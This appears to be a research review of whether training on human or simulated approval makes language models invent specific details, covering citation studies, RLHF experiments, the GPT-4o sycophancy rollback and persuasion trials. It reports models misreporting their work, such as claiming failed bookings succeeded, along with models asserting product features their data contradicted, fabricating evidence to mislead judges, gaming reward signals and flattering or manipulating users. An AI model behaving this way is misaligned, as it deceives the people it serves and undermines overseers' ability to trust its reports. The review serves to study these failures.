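A precise claim can be false in more ways than a vague one. "Caffeine gives a small boost" is true for a wide range of effect sizes, while "6.8% in 212 club runners" is true only if the percentage, the number of runners and the type of runner are all correct. Readers may still find the precise one more believable.

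Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus found something similar with mock jurors in 1989. Eyewitnesses who recalled trivial details had more influence on the verdict, even when the details had nothing to do with the culprit. The jurors seem to have taken the details as a sign of a good memory. This result has been replicated much less than the conjunction fallacy, but it is closer to the coffee example, where the number of runners has no bearing on whether caffeine works and mainly suggests that somebody read the paper.

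### Citations

A citation is probably the purest example of this kind of detail. It indicates that evidence exists and where to find it, and most of its effect on readers comes before anyone checks the source.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes over seven weeks on a public website where visitors asked their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. They included features of the answers in the standard statistical model for pairwise votes, and found that answers with more citations tended to win (a coefficient of 0.209). For about 800 conversations, an automated system opened the cited pages and classified each one as supporting the claim it was cited for, contradicting it or being irrelevant.

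Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. For either kind, a lead of one unit on the study's normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. On average, answers seem to have gained about as much from citations that didn't support their claims as from citations that did.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer that makes many claims will tend to have more citations of both kinds, and voters may have liked the claims rather than the citations. Irrelevant citations are also harder to detect than invented ones can be. The models had searched the web, so the cited pages generally existed, and a reader would have had to read a page to discover the problem, whereas a made-up link can fail at the first click. The result is good evidence that voters didn't check closely, but weaker evidence that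 they would accept a source that doesn't exist.

Experts seem at first to want the opposite. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two datasets of choices between answers to scientific questions. SciArena, released in 2025, supplied 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA supplied 169 by 31 PhD-level annotators. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of being chosen changes when its lead over the other answer on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

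| Feature of the answer | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatched citations | not measured | −10.1 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

These raters preferred fewer citations but a wider range of sources. The definition of variety removes much of the conflict with Search Arena. Hou and colleagues measured it as

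$$C_D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. An answer that cites the same four papers twice each also scores 2, with twice as many citations. Because the analysis holds variety fixed, its penalty for extra citations falls largely on this sort of repetition. A researcher who dislikes seeing the same paper cited five times may be quite happy to see five papers.

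The raters and their tasks also differed. Visitors to Search Arena asked about anything from health to the stock market and voted for the answer they preferred. The SciArena raters were researchers who judged answers about scientific literature and had access to the cited sources. They may have recognised some of the papers, and they know that a long string of references can be padding. Both models in SciArena also worked from the same retrieved documents, so one answer was less likely to look much better researched than the other.

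The penalty for mismatches doesn't prove that experts check sources, because anybody can spot a mismatch without opening a paper. A mismatch here means that a number in the text has no entry in the reference list, or that an entry in the list has no number in the text. A fictitious trial by Harlow and Petersen, correctly numbered and listed, would not count as one. The estimate of the penalty also comes from only 169 comparisons.

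Developers often use language models as judges to save money, and Hou and colleagues tested four of them. None penalized mismatches as strongly as human raters did. When the researchers put wrong years in the reference list or scrambled the titles, the judges' preference for the altered answer fell by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web links so that titles no longer matched their addresses lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges could not open the links, so they had little way to check where each one led.

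### Fake citations before and after post-training

If people reward citations without checking them, training on their choices might teach models to invent sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in open models with published versions from several stages of training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to capture.

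The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no genuine source to cite. Twelve versions of three models answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. The study then used databases and a language model with web search to check whether the cited works existed.

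On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fake citation rose from 4.8% before post-training (all training after the initial training on text prediction) to 56.7% at the end. But preference training can't explain most of this rise, because it happened earlier. Compared with the original models, the odds of a fake citation were about 10 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 17 times as high after preference training, and no higher after the final stage.

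Imitating the example answers seems to have been enough to produce most of the behaviour, but approval may still have contributed. The odds rose again after preference training, and whoever selected the examples may have preferred answers with sources, as raters do.

The original models also rarely cited anything. OLMo 2, for example, gave a citation in 5% of its answers before post-training and 76% after. The study counts an answer as fabricated if it contains even one fake citation, so the figure can rise just because a model cites more. It is therefore closer to a measure of false claims per answer than of accuracy per claim.

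The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two academic citations, the share of post-trained models' answers with a fake rose from 34% to 74%. A prompt that asked for three thorough paragraphs and didn't mention sources raised it to only 45%, so length was not the main reason. In the three original models, the citation request lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%, largely because they stopped citing. A larger analysis with fifteen versions added a fourth original model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose rate rose from 48% to 72%, as it had in the post-trained models.

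Instruction following alone could explain all this. A model that has learned to follow instructions but can't look anything up will supply two references because the user asked for two. Naboulsi accepts that the study can't rule this out. The reward-hacking account also predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure works, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it, and this didn't happen. The original test had too little statistical power to settle the point, but the enlarged test, which had more, gave an estimate slightly in the opposite direction.

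Naboulsi also built a preference model that used only surface features of the citations: their number, whether they followed a standard format, and whether their authors and venues were plausible. Naboulsi trained it on answers from one family of models and tested it on pairs of answers from another. It scored the post-trained answer above the original model's answer 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both had the same number of citations, with ties counted as half. Nearly all of its preference came from the number of citations rather than how scholarly they looked.

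This shows how easily a simple reward could favour a model that fabricates more. No human raters took part, so it doesn't show what people would choose. Search Arena is better evidence of that, and it also suggests that quantity matters a lot.

All four of the study's planned experiments have produced results, though some are narrower than planned. The fourth trained a probe to separate real from fake citations using the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. Given one of each, the probe picked out the fake 89% of the time. A probe trained on general true and false statements failed at the same task. Neither result shows that the model knows its citations are fake. Fifteen of the 23 planned open versions have been run, but the planned probe of a 70-billion-parameter model and the planned tests of closed commercial models have not.

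An experiment that changes the reward during training could show whether the reward causes fabrication, but it has only been proposed. The size of the effects is also uncertain. In a sample that one person checked by hand, the automated checks caught 78% of the fake citations, and about one in five of the citations they flagged as fake was real.

### Length, jargon and vagueness

Longer answers won more often in Search Arena. The coefficient for length was 0.334, larger than the one for citations, but it was only 0.156 for simple factual questions. Preferring longer answers is often sensible, since they usually contain more information. It would be a flaw only if people also liked length that added no information.

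In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They showed each pair to people, to four reward models and to three commercial models acting as judges. The human majority preferred the padded version in only 34% of pairs (they could also call a tie), while the reward models preferred it in 60%. For added jargon, the figures were 21% for people and about 48% for the reward models. People seem to like what usually comes with length and technical language, while reward models have learned to reward the features themselves.

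The results for vagueness are the strongest evidence here against the idea that training on preferences must favour specific detail. The test used questions about research on language processing, each with two answers of roughly equal length. One answer explained a single point in depth, and the other touched on many aspects without saying much about any of them. The reward models preferred the vague answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The commercial judges also favoured vagueness more than people did.

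So even if people prefer specific answers, as the hypothesis requires, the reward model may not pass that preference on to the policy, which limits what we can conclude from human ratings alone. Training against these reward models would probably encourage broad, empty surveys more than invented clinical trials.

The results call for some caution because the human judges of vagueness were three of the researchers, all four reward models learned from the same preference dataset, and nobody checked whether the specific answers were true. The vague answers in this study also made many general statements with full confidence instead of hedging, so rewarding them still rewards saying more.

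Bharadwaj and colleagues also largely corrected the reward models' bias toward vague answers by fine-tuning them on about 1,000 extra examples in which the vague answer was the worse one. The models' preference for vagueness fell by about 30 percentage points, which brought them closer to human judgement. However, the extra examples taught them only to reject vague answers and did not teach them to check facts.

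## What fine-tuning on approval did to accuracy

Researchers can't tell for certain from a preference dataset what training on it would do, so they have to train a model on approval and compare it with the original. Several groups have done this, mostly with small models and with a reward model or another language model in place of live human raters. Some counted false statements. Others measured how agreeable the model became or how often people believed it, which is weaker evidence about invented facts.

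### Convincing judges without being right

Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The reading model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The programming model worked on benchmark problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

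The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on answers and arguments from the same kind of task, and the other used one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. Afterwards, 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) judged the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

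| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same problems. The figure in that column rose by 24.1 points for reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programming. In the first row, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

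The judges were no less careful with the trained model's work. Those reading passages used their full three minutes for both models, and those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But a typical passage was about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), and few people can read more than a fifth of that in three minutes.

Wen and colleagues examined why the reading judges accepted wrong answers and found that some of the arguments relied on made-up evidence. One argument cited a 2008 estimate by "Robert Kiley and colleagues" that open-access publishing would raise Australia's GDP by $25.8 million a year, or 0.03%. Those two figures are inconsistent, because together they imply an economy less than a tenth of Australia's actual size. The judge wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

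Wen and colleagues' finding is very close to the Harlow and Petersen example, but it doesn't show that training made the model invent more. Both versions of the model fabricated evidence. The untrained version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer, and the trained version's were more convincing. Wen and colleagues base this on examples and judges' comments, and did not count the inventions. They measured how often people believed wrong answers, for whatever reason. The trained model also contradicted itself less and made subtler reasoning errors.

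Invented facts played no part in the programming task. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the judge found the mistake because the program was laid out more clearly.

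Training the same models on correctness itself served as a control. With this reward, more answers were right, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong answers fooled people much less often than after training on the other rewards. The reward didn't favor better arguments from the reading model, and judges often said they were unsure. So reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make wrong answers more convincing, and the effect depends a good deal on the reward.

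### What the model and its grader could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs in the training code may explain much of this result. They found that their copy of the reading model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, always A in some runs and always B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

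The code contains a possible explanation. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but never the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. In those cases, the model in training could do little except guess and make the guess sound good.

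They repeated the version with the Chatbot Arena reward after making several changes. Both the model and the reward model now saw the full story, which required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts. The model also reasoned before choosing an answer instead of justifying the choice afterwards. The reward model had clearer instructions, including marks that showed which quotations were genuine. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

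To see which change mattered, they hid the stories again but kept the new model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain had come from seeing the story. But the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. It therefore seems to depend on the older model or on the wording of the instructions, and this experiment doesn't show which.

A sceptic could reasonably give little weight to the effect's disappearance in the re-examination. When a model must choose between two answers without seeing the story, it will be right about half the time whatever the reward encourages. It could learn to invent much better quotations without becoming more or less accurate. Chandna and colleagues did not count invented quotations or show the new answers to people, so their test could not have detected this. They also left out the reading version with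 the task-specific reward, and they inspected the programming code without retraining that model. That code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the judges. Each full run needed eight large processors for about three days, more than their academic budget could easily cover.

Wen and colleagues replied that the weak reward was deliberate. They argued that real raters can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article imitates their situation, and that many developers cut long texts to save computing power. They also said they had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen's paper calls its training standard without explaining any of this. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs,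 and the article isn't among them, but a reader could easily overlook what that implies.

People accepted the trained models' wrong answers more often, and no repeat of the human study has contradicted this. The result is poor evidence about a developer whose model and raters can both consult the relevant text. The only available rerun of that case found a large gain in accuracy. The result is better evidence about questions where neither the model nor the raters can consult such text. This may well be the situation when someone asks a chatbot without web access about trials of caffeine in club runners, because the model has no such trial in its memory and the rater has no time to search for one.

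### Telling customers what they want to hear

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues measured invention more cleanly by controlling exactly what information the model had. They gave an online shopping assistant a table of product features that the customer couldn't see. The customer saw three products and their prices and asked which of them had a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. For the cheapest product, the researchers set the table entry for that feature to present, absent or not specified, and kept the rest of the scenario the same. Another language model then classified the assistant's answer about the feature in each of the 3,600 resulting scenarios.

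The assistants came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group. The researchers trained them on the preferences of a simulated customer, played by Llama 3.1 70B, which rated the service as soon as the conversation ended. The table below shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table said | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
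|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The trained assistants answered yes to nearly everything. When the feature was not specified, Llama-3-8B's answers acknowledged this 62.3% of the time before training and only 9.7% of the time afterwards.

These figures also give a rough estimate of accuracy per claim. The three conditions were equally common, so about 73% of Llama-3-8B's positive claims had support in its table before training (87.5 out of 120.2), and 39% did afterwards. For Llama-2-7B, the share fell from 65% to 39%. Some of the unsupported claims could be true by luck, since a screen of unspecified resolution might turn out to be 8K, but the assistant had no basis for them. Accuracy per claim fell sharply for both models, and by the standard set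 at the start, such a fall is the stronger kind of evidence.

It is less clear that the reward favoured detail for its own sake. When the feature was not specified, the assistant's claims that it was missing fell from 16.8% to 5.8% after training. Training on a simple preference for specific answers should have increased these claims as well as claims that the feature was present. The simulated customer seems to have rewarded good news, and the best news was a definite statement that the product had the feature. The claims were specific and easy to check, but they were all about product features, and the experiment did not measure invented studies or statistics.

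#### Belief and assertion

The assistant could have made these claims because training had confused it about the products. To test this, Liang and colleagues used their measure of indifference to truth, the Bullshit Index. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and took the probability it gave to the first token of its answer as its belief $p$. The index is $1 - |r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between this belief and what the model told the customer:

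$$r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief for statements the model asserted, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it denied, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it asserted.

Suppose the model gives four televisions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of having an 8K screen. If it tells customers that only the first two have one, the index is 0.01. If it says the first three have one, the index rises to 0.35. If it says only the first and last have one, the index is 1, because its claims are uncorrelated with its probabilities. The index can't be calculated for a model that says yes every time, because there are no denials to compare with.

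The index rose by 0.285 after training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Training reduced the accuracy of the models' claims more than that of their beliefs, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it mainly made the models less committed to reporting the truth. When the table listed a feature as absent and the model's neutral answer agreed, telling the customer that the product had the feature meets this report's definition of deception. When the table gave no value, the model often had no firm belief to contradict, so indifference to the truth is probably a better description.

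The effect was much weaker outside the shopping scenarios. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in those scenarios, but only by 9.4% in a broader test with 100 kinds of assistant and by 4.2% on political questions. A language model labeled the claims as unverified, and people agreed with each other very little when applying the same labels. The counts of false product claims are more reliable because they come from checking statements against a table.

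Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of misleading language harmed the customer. Unverified claims did about as much harm after training as before. The harm from "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements, nearly doubled, making it the most harmful kind. Checking individual facts would not catch paltering, because an assistant might accurately praise a vacuum cleaner's filter and say nothing about its battery.

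#### Bookings that never happened

The same thing happens when the hidden information is an error message. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one of their four settings, the assistant tries to make a booking for a user, and the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant sees. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and it soon learned to say the booking had succeeded.

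The trained model also made up details. When one user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival, the tool returned an error and an instruction not to give incorrect information. The original model said there was a slight technical issue and offered to try again. The trained model said it had retrieved the information and that a pass was available for 23 to 25 June at a total cost of $50. The tool had provided none of these details. This is a clear example of a model learning from approval to invent specific facts, although the researchers measured how often the assistant lied about bookings and did not count invented dates and prices separately.

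Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this could stop the assistant from lying about successful bookings. But the assistant still got poor ratings for admitting an error, and it began to avoid admitting errors by discouraging people from booking at all. For example, it told the festival-goer that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring.

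### Ratings after the purchase

In both the shop and the booking task, the user rates the assistant before finding out what happened. Liang and colleagues propose asking for the rating later. In *RLHS*, the simulated customer decides what to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and only then rates the assistant.

The argument for this can be written in two lines. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, $z$ the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and $U$ the value the customer will get. Then

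$$\text{immediate rating} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)]$$

$$\text{rating in hindsight} = E_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

where $b$ is what the customer believes and $P$ is a simulation of what is actually true. The assistant's words affect $z$ in both cases, because they influence what the customer buys. In the first case, they also affect what the customer expects to receive. An assistant can therefore raise an immediate rating by making the customer too optimistic, which is the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues described. In hindsight this doesn't work. The simulation may contain mistakes, but they don't depend on what the assistant said, so it gains nothing by trying to influence them.

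Liang and colleagues measured the customer's real benefit by scoring a purchase −1 if it lacked the required feature, 1 if it was the cheapest suitable product, and less than 1 if it was suitable but a cheaper suitable product was available. No purchase scored 0. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose. A gap between satisfaction and benefit also appeared when they trained assistants to recommend restaurants and online courses.

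Two hundred people then tested the shopping assistants. Each person received a requirement, asked an assistant about the products, made a decision, and rated the service before and after learning the outcome.

| Assistant trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after outcome | Benefit score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

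The first ratings were almost the same. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, they did not correlate significantly with how well the customer had done. So real people were no better than the simulated customer at noticing that they had been misled. This partly answers the objection that no humans took part in the training, but the study covered only ten scenarios, and the assistants' replies were written in advance.

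The habit of inventing features didn't spread far beyond shopping conversations. On a general set of hallucination tests where higher scores are better, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. The rise to 0.50 is encouraging because the training used only shopping conversations. The fall to 0.43 is tiny compared with the change in the shopping conversations, so a model can learn to make unsupported claims in one setting and do almost as well as before in others.

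Rating answers in hindsight helps only when the rater can tell from the outcome that an answer was false. A customer who wanted an 8K television will find out that the one he bought isn't 8K, but a runner who drinks coffee because of the Harlow and Petersen trial will probably never discover that the trial doesn't exist, since his next race may go well anyway. Even in the simulated shop, the outcome came from the same feature table that held the correct answer, so the rating partly rewarded correctness.

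### Longer answers and more false facts

The shopping and booking assistants learned to give favourable answers. Rewards for general chatbots often favour more detailed answers, but the extra facts may be false. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) counted true and false facts before and after this sort of training.

The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The model both wrote these answers and graded them on how well they followed the instruction, so no human rated them. An automatic judge preferred the new model's answers to the old one's 72.9% of the time. The counts below use the FActScore method.

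| Prompts | Correct facts per answer | False facts per answer | Average accuracy per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
| Factual questions from a general benchmark | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| Knowledge questions from several sources | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

Both false and correct facts increased on all three sets of prompts. In the table, which gives each answer equal weight, accuracy per claim changed by three points or less, falling on two sets and rising on the other. Accuracy on the third set falls slightly in the table, but rises from about 45% to 51% if each claim has equal weight, because longer answers contribute more claims. Answers became 22% longer for biographies and well over 50% longer on the other two sets.

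This looks like a rise in information density, with little change in the share of claims that are wrong. An example from Lin and colleagues fits the earlier point about easy and hard questions. The trained model wrote a detailed and mostly correct biography of Ji Sung, a well-known actor, but its equally detailed biography of the obscure Marianne McAndrew had many errors.

Most of the loss in accuracy came before the preference training. Given five examples to imitate, the original text-predicting model wrote biographies with an average of 13.5 false facts, and 53.1% of its claims were right. Fine-tuning on human-written answers nearly doubled the number of false facts to 26.8 and cut accuracy to 44.7%. Naboulsi's study of fake citations found the same pattern. People who write answers for fine-tuning include facts that the model hasn't learned, and this seems to train it to supply such details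 whether or not it has learned them.

Lin and colleagues tested this explanation more directly in a pilot study with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The model's biographies were 55.4% accurate when it could look things up and 39.1% accurate when it wrote from memory. They then trained a copy to prefer the looked-up biographies to the ones written from memory. When this copy wrote from memory, its accuracy dropped to 23.5%, with 34.9 false facts per biography. When they instead trained a copy on the more accurate of its own attempts, accuracy rose to 41.6%.

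I find this the most surprising result in the group because the preferred biographies were more accurate. Raters who always chose the more accurate answer could still teach a model to fabricate if those answers contained facts the model had not learned. To fix this, the answers being compared would have to come from a model that had learned the same facts as the one in training. Better-informed raters would not be enough.

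Llama-2-Chat, the version that Meta trained on its own private data, wrote biographies that averaged 43.6 false facts and were 33.2% accurate. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that standard training on commercial data may encourage hallucination. The result doesn't show which stage of training was responsible, because Meta used different data throughout. They reduced false facts without making the answers less helpful by combining training on the model's own knowledge with a separate reward for factual accuracy.

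### Thumbs-up ratings in a live product

A model trained on ratings from ordinary users, unlike one trained on ratings from paid raters, may know something about the person who will rate it. Williams and colleagues tested this in therapy-like conversations where some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from notes about their character and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

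This is agreeableness, and so is the model's behaviour in a political setting, where it learned to endorse whatever view the user's question implied. In a fourth setting, it learned to leave out the drawbacks when advising people who were undecided about doing something risky. Only the booking task directly tested whether the model invented facts. Existing sycophancy tests often showed little or no change after any of this training, including for the model that lied about bookings, so a developer who relied on them could miss both problems.

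In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, an aim similar to that of hindsight ratings.

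This is the only case here in which the approval came from users of a real product. Approval from users in a small trial also helped the update through testing, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Several changes went out together, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

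OpenAI's account of the update describes flattery and misplaced encouragement but gives no count of false claims before or after it, so it provides no evidence either way about invented facts. The company had tests for hallucination at the time but used them mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to release a model. After the rollback, it said hallucination and deception would become grounds for blocking a launch.

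## Persuasion experiments with human participants

Most of the fine-tuning experiments used simulated raters. OpenAI used human raters but published no count of false claims. Persuasion experiments can provide both human participants and a count of false claims, because people talk with a model set up to change their minds and researchers then check what it told them. However, these experiments reward the model for persuading people rather than for gaining their approval.

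### Counting claims in 91,000 conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest such study in *Science* in December 2025. UK adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. Across the paper's three studies, 42,357 individuals took part, but the reported total of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. On average, the conversations moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

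GPT-4o listed the checkable claims in every message. It found 466,769 in 668,823 messages, which means many messages contained none. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 messages, and their accuracy scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. The correlation would probably be a little lower for a typical set of messages, in which most claims are accurate. The researchers chose messages whose accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100, and such a mixed set is easier to rank. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results are therefore more reliable for comparing conditions than for estimating the exact share of false claims in any one condition.

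The persuasive effects may not be as large in ordinary life. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that people outside an experiment hear many competing messages and can ignore a political chatbot.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues used best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picked each reply from 12 candidates, or from 20 in the third study. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations for which the researchers knew how far the participant's opinion had moved.

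The researchers trained the reward model without accuracy scores and randomly assigned participants to conversations with or without selection. Any difference in accuracy between the two groups is therefore a side effect of selecting for persuasion. This is one of the cleanest tests of the hypothesis with human participants.

The table shows how selection affected two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, alongside three other comparisons from the study.

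| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, Llama 3.1 | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive dialogues, Llama 3.1 | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

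Selection made the Llama models about a third more persuasive. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered accuracy per claim. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the loss of accuracy is small, at one more false claim in every 45.

Selecting replies with a reward model added only 0.63 points of persuasion on commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because these models give more consistent replies. That explanation fits the covariance rule described earlier, since selection has little effect on a behaviour that hardly varies between candidates.

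The second row of the table comes from fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 highly persuasive dialogues from the first study. This training made the models more accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Accuracy may have improved because some of the dialogues came from GPT-4o, whose claims were more accurate than those of the smaller Llama model. In the *FLAME* experiments, imitating human-written answers made biographies less accurate, so the effect of imitation on accuracy seems to depend a good deal on what the model copies.

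The March 2025 version of GPT-4o produced the most striking result. It was the most persuasive of the unmodified models, and its claims were far less accurate than those of the version from the previous August. If OpenAI had made the newer version by training the older one harder on user approval, this would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. But OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, and the difference could have come from other training data or from a new style of answer. (This version came out before the flattering update of April 2025.)

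Persuasiveness and accuracy can increase together. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same fine-tuning, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, presumably because a model that knows more can find more true things to say. Each tenfold increase in training computation added 1.83 points of persuasion.

### How much the number of claims explains

The study also compared eight instructions for how to persuade. Telling the model to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing both did worse than the bare instruction. Tailoring the conversation to information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

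Across the eight instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.77, but the interval around it runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight instructions to compare. In a separate analysis of every condition in the study, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect overall and 75% among commercial models.

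The figure of 0.30 points per claim explains some of the results much better than others. To estimate what a model built for maximum persuasion could do, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict persuasion from the settings of each conversation. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, opinions actually moved by 15.9 points, 6.5 more than average, and there were about 17 more claims than average. At 0.30 points each, those extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points.

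For reward-model selection, however, 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, perhaps more relevant claims or better phrasing. Selecting replies for persuasion therefore differs from selecting them for density, which may be one reason reward-model selection reduced accuracy so little.

Later experiments show more clearly that facts persuade than that more facts persuade more. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* on the same day as the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that opinions of the opposing candidate moved by 1.5 to 4 points in the United States and by about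 10 in Canada and Poland. When the researchers stopped a chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

*Just the Facts* (2026) found the same in conversations meant to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Of the variations tested, only an instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument clearly changed how persuasive the model was. Asking the model to be as brief as possible halved the length of its replies and cut its claims by about a third, to 17.7 per conversation, with no detectable loss of persuasion.

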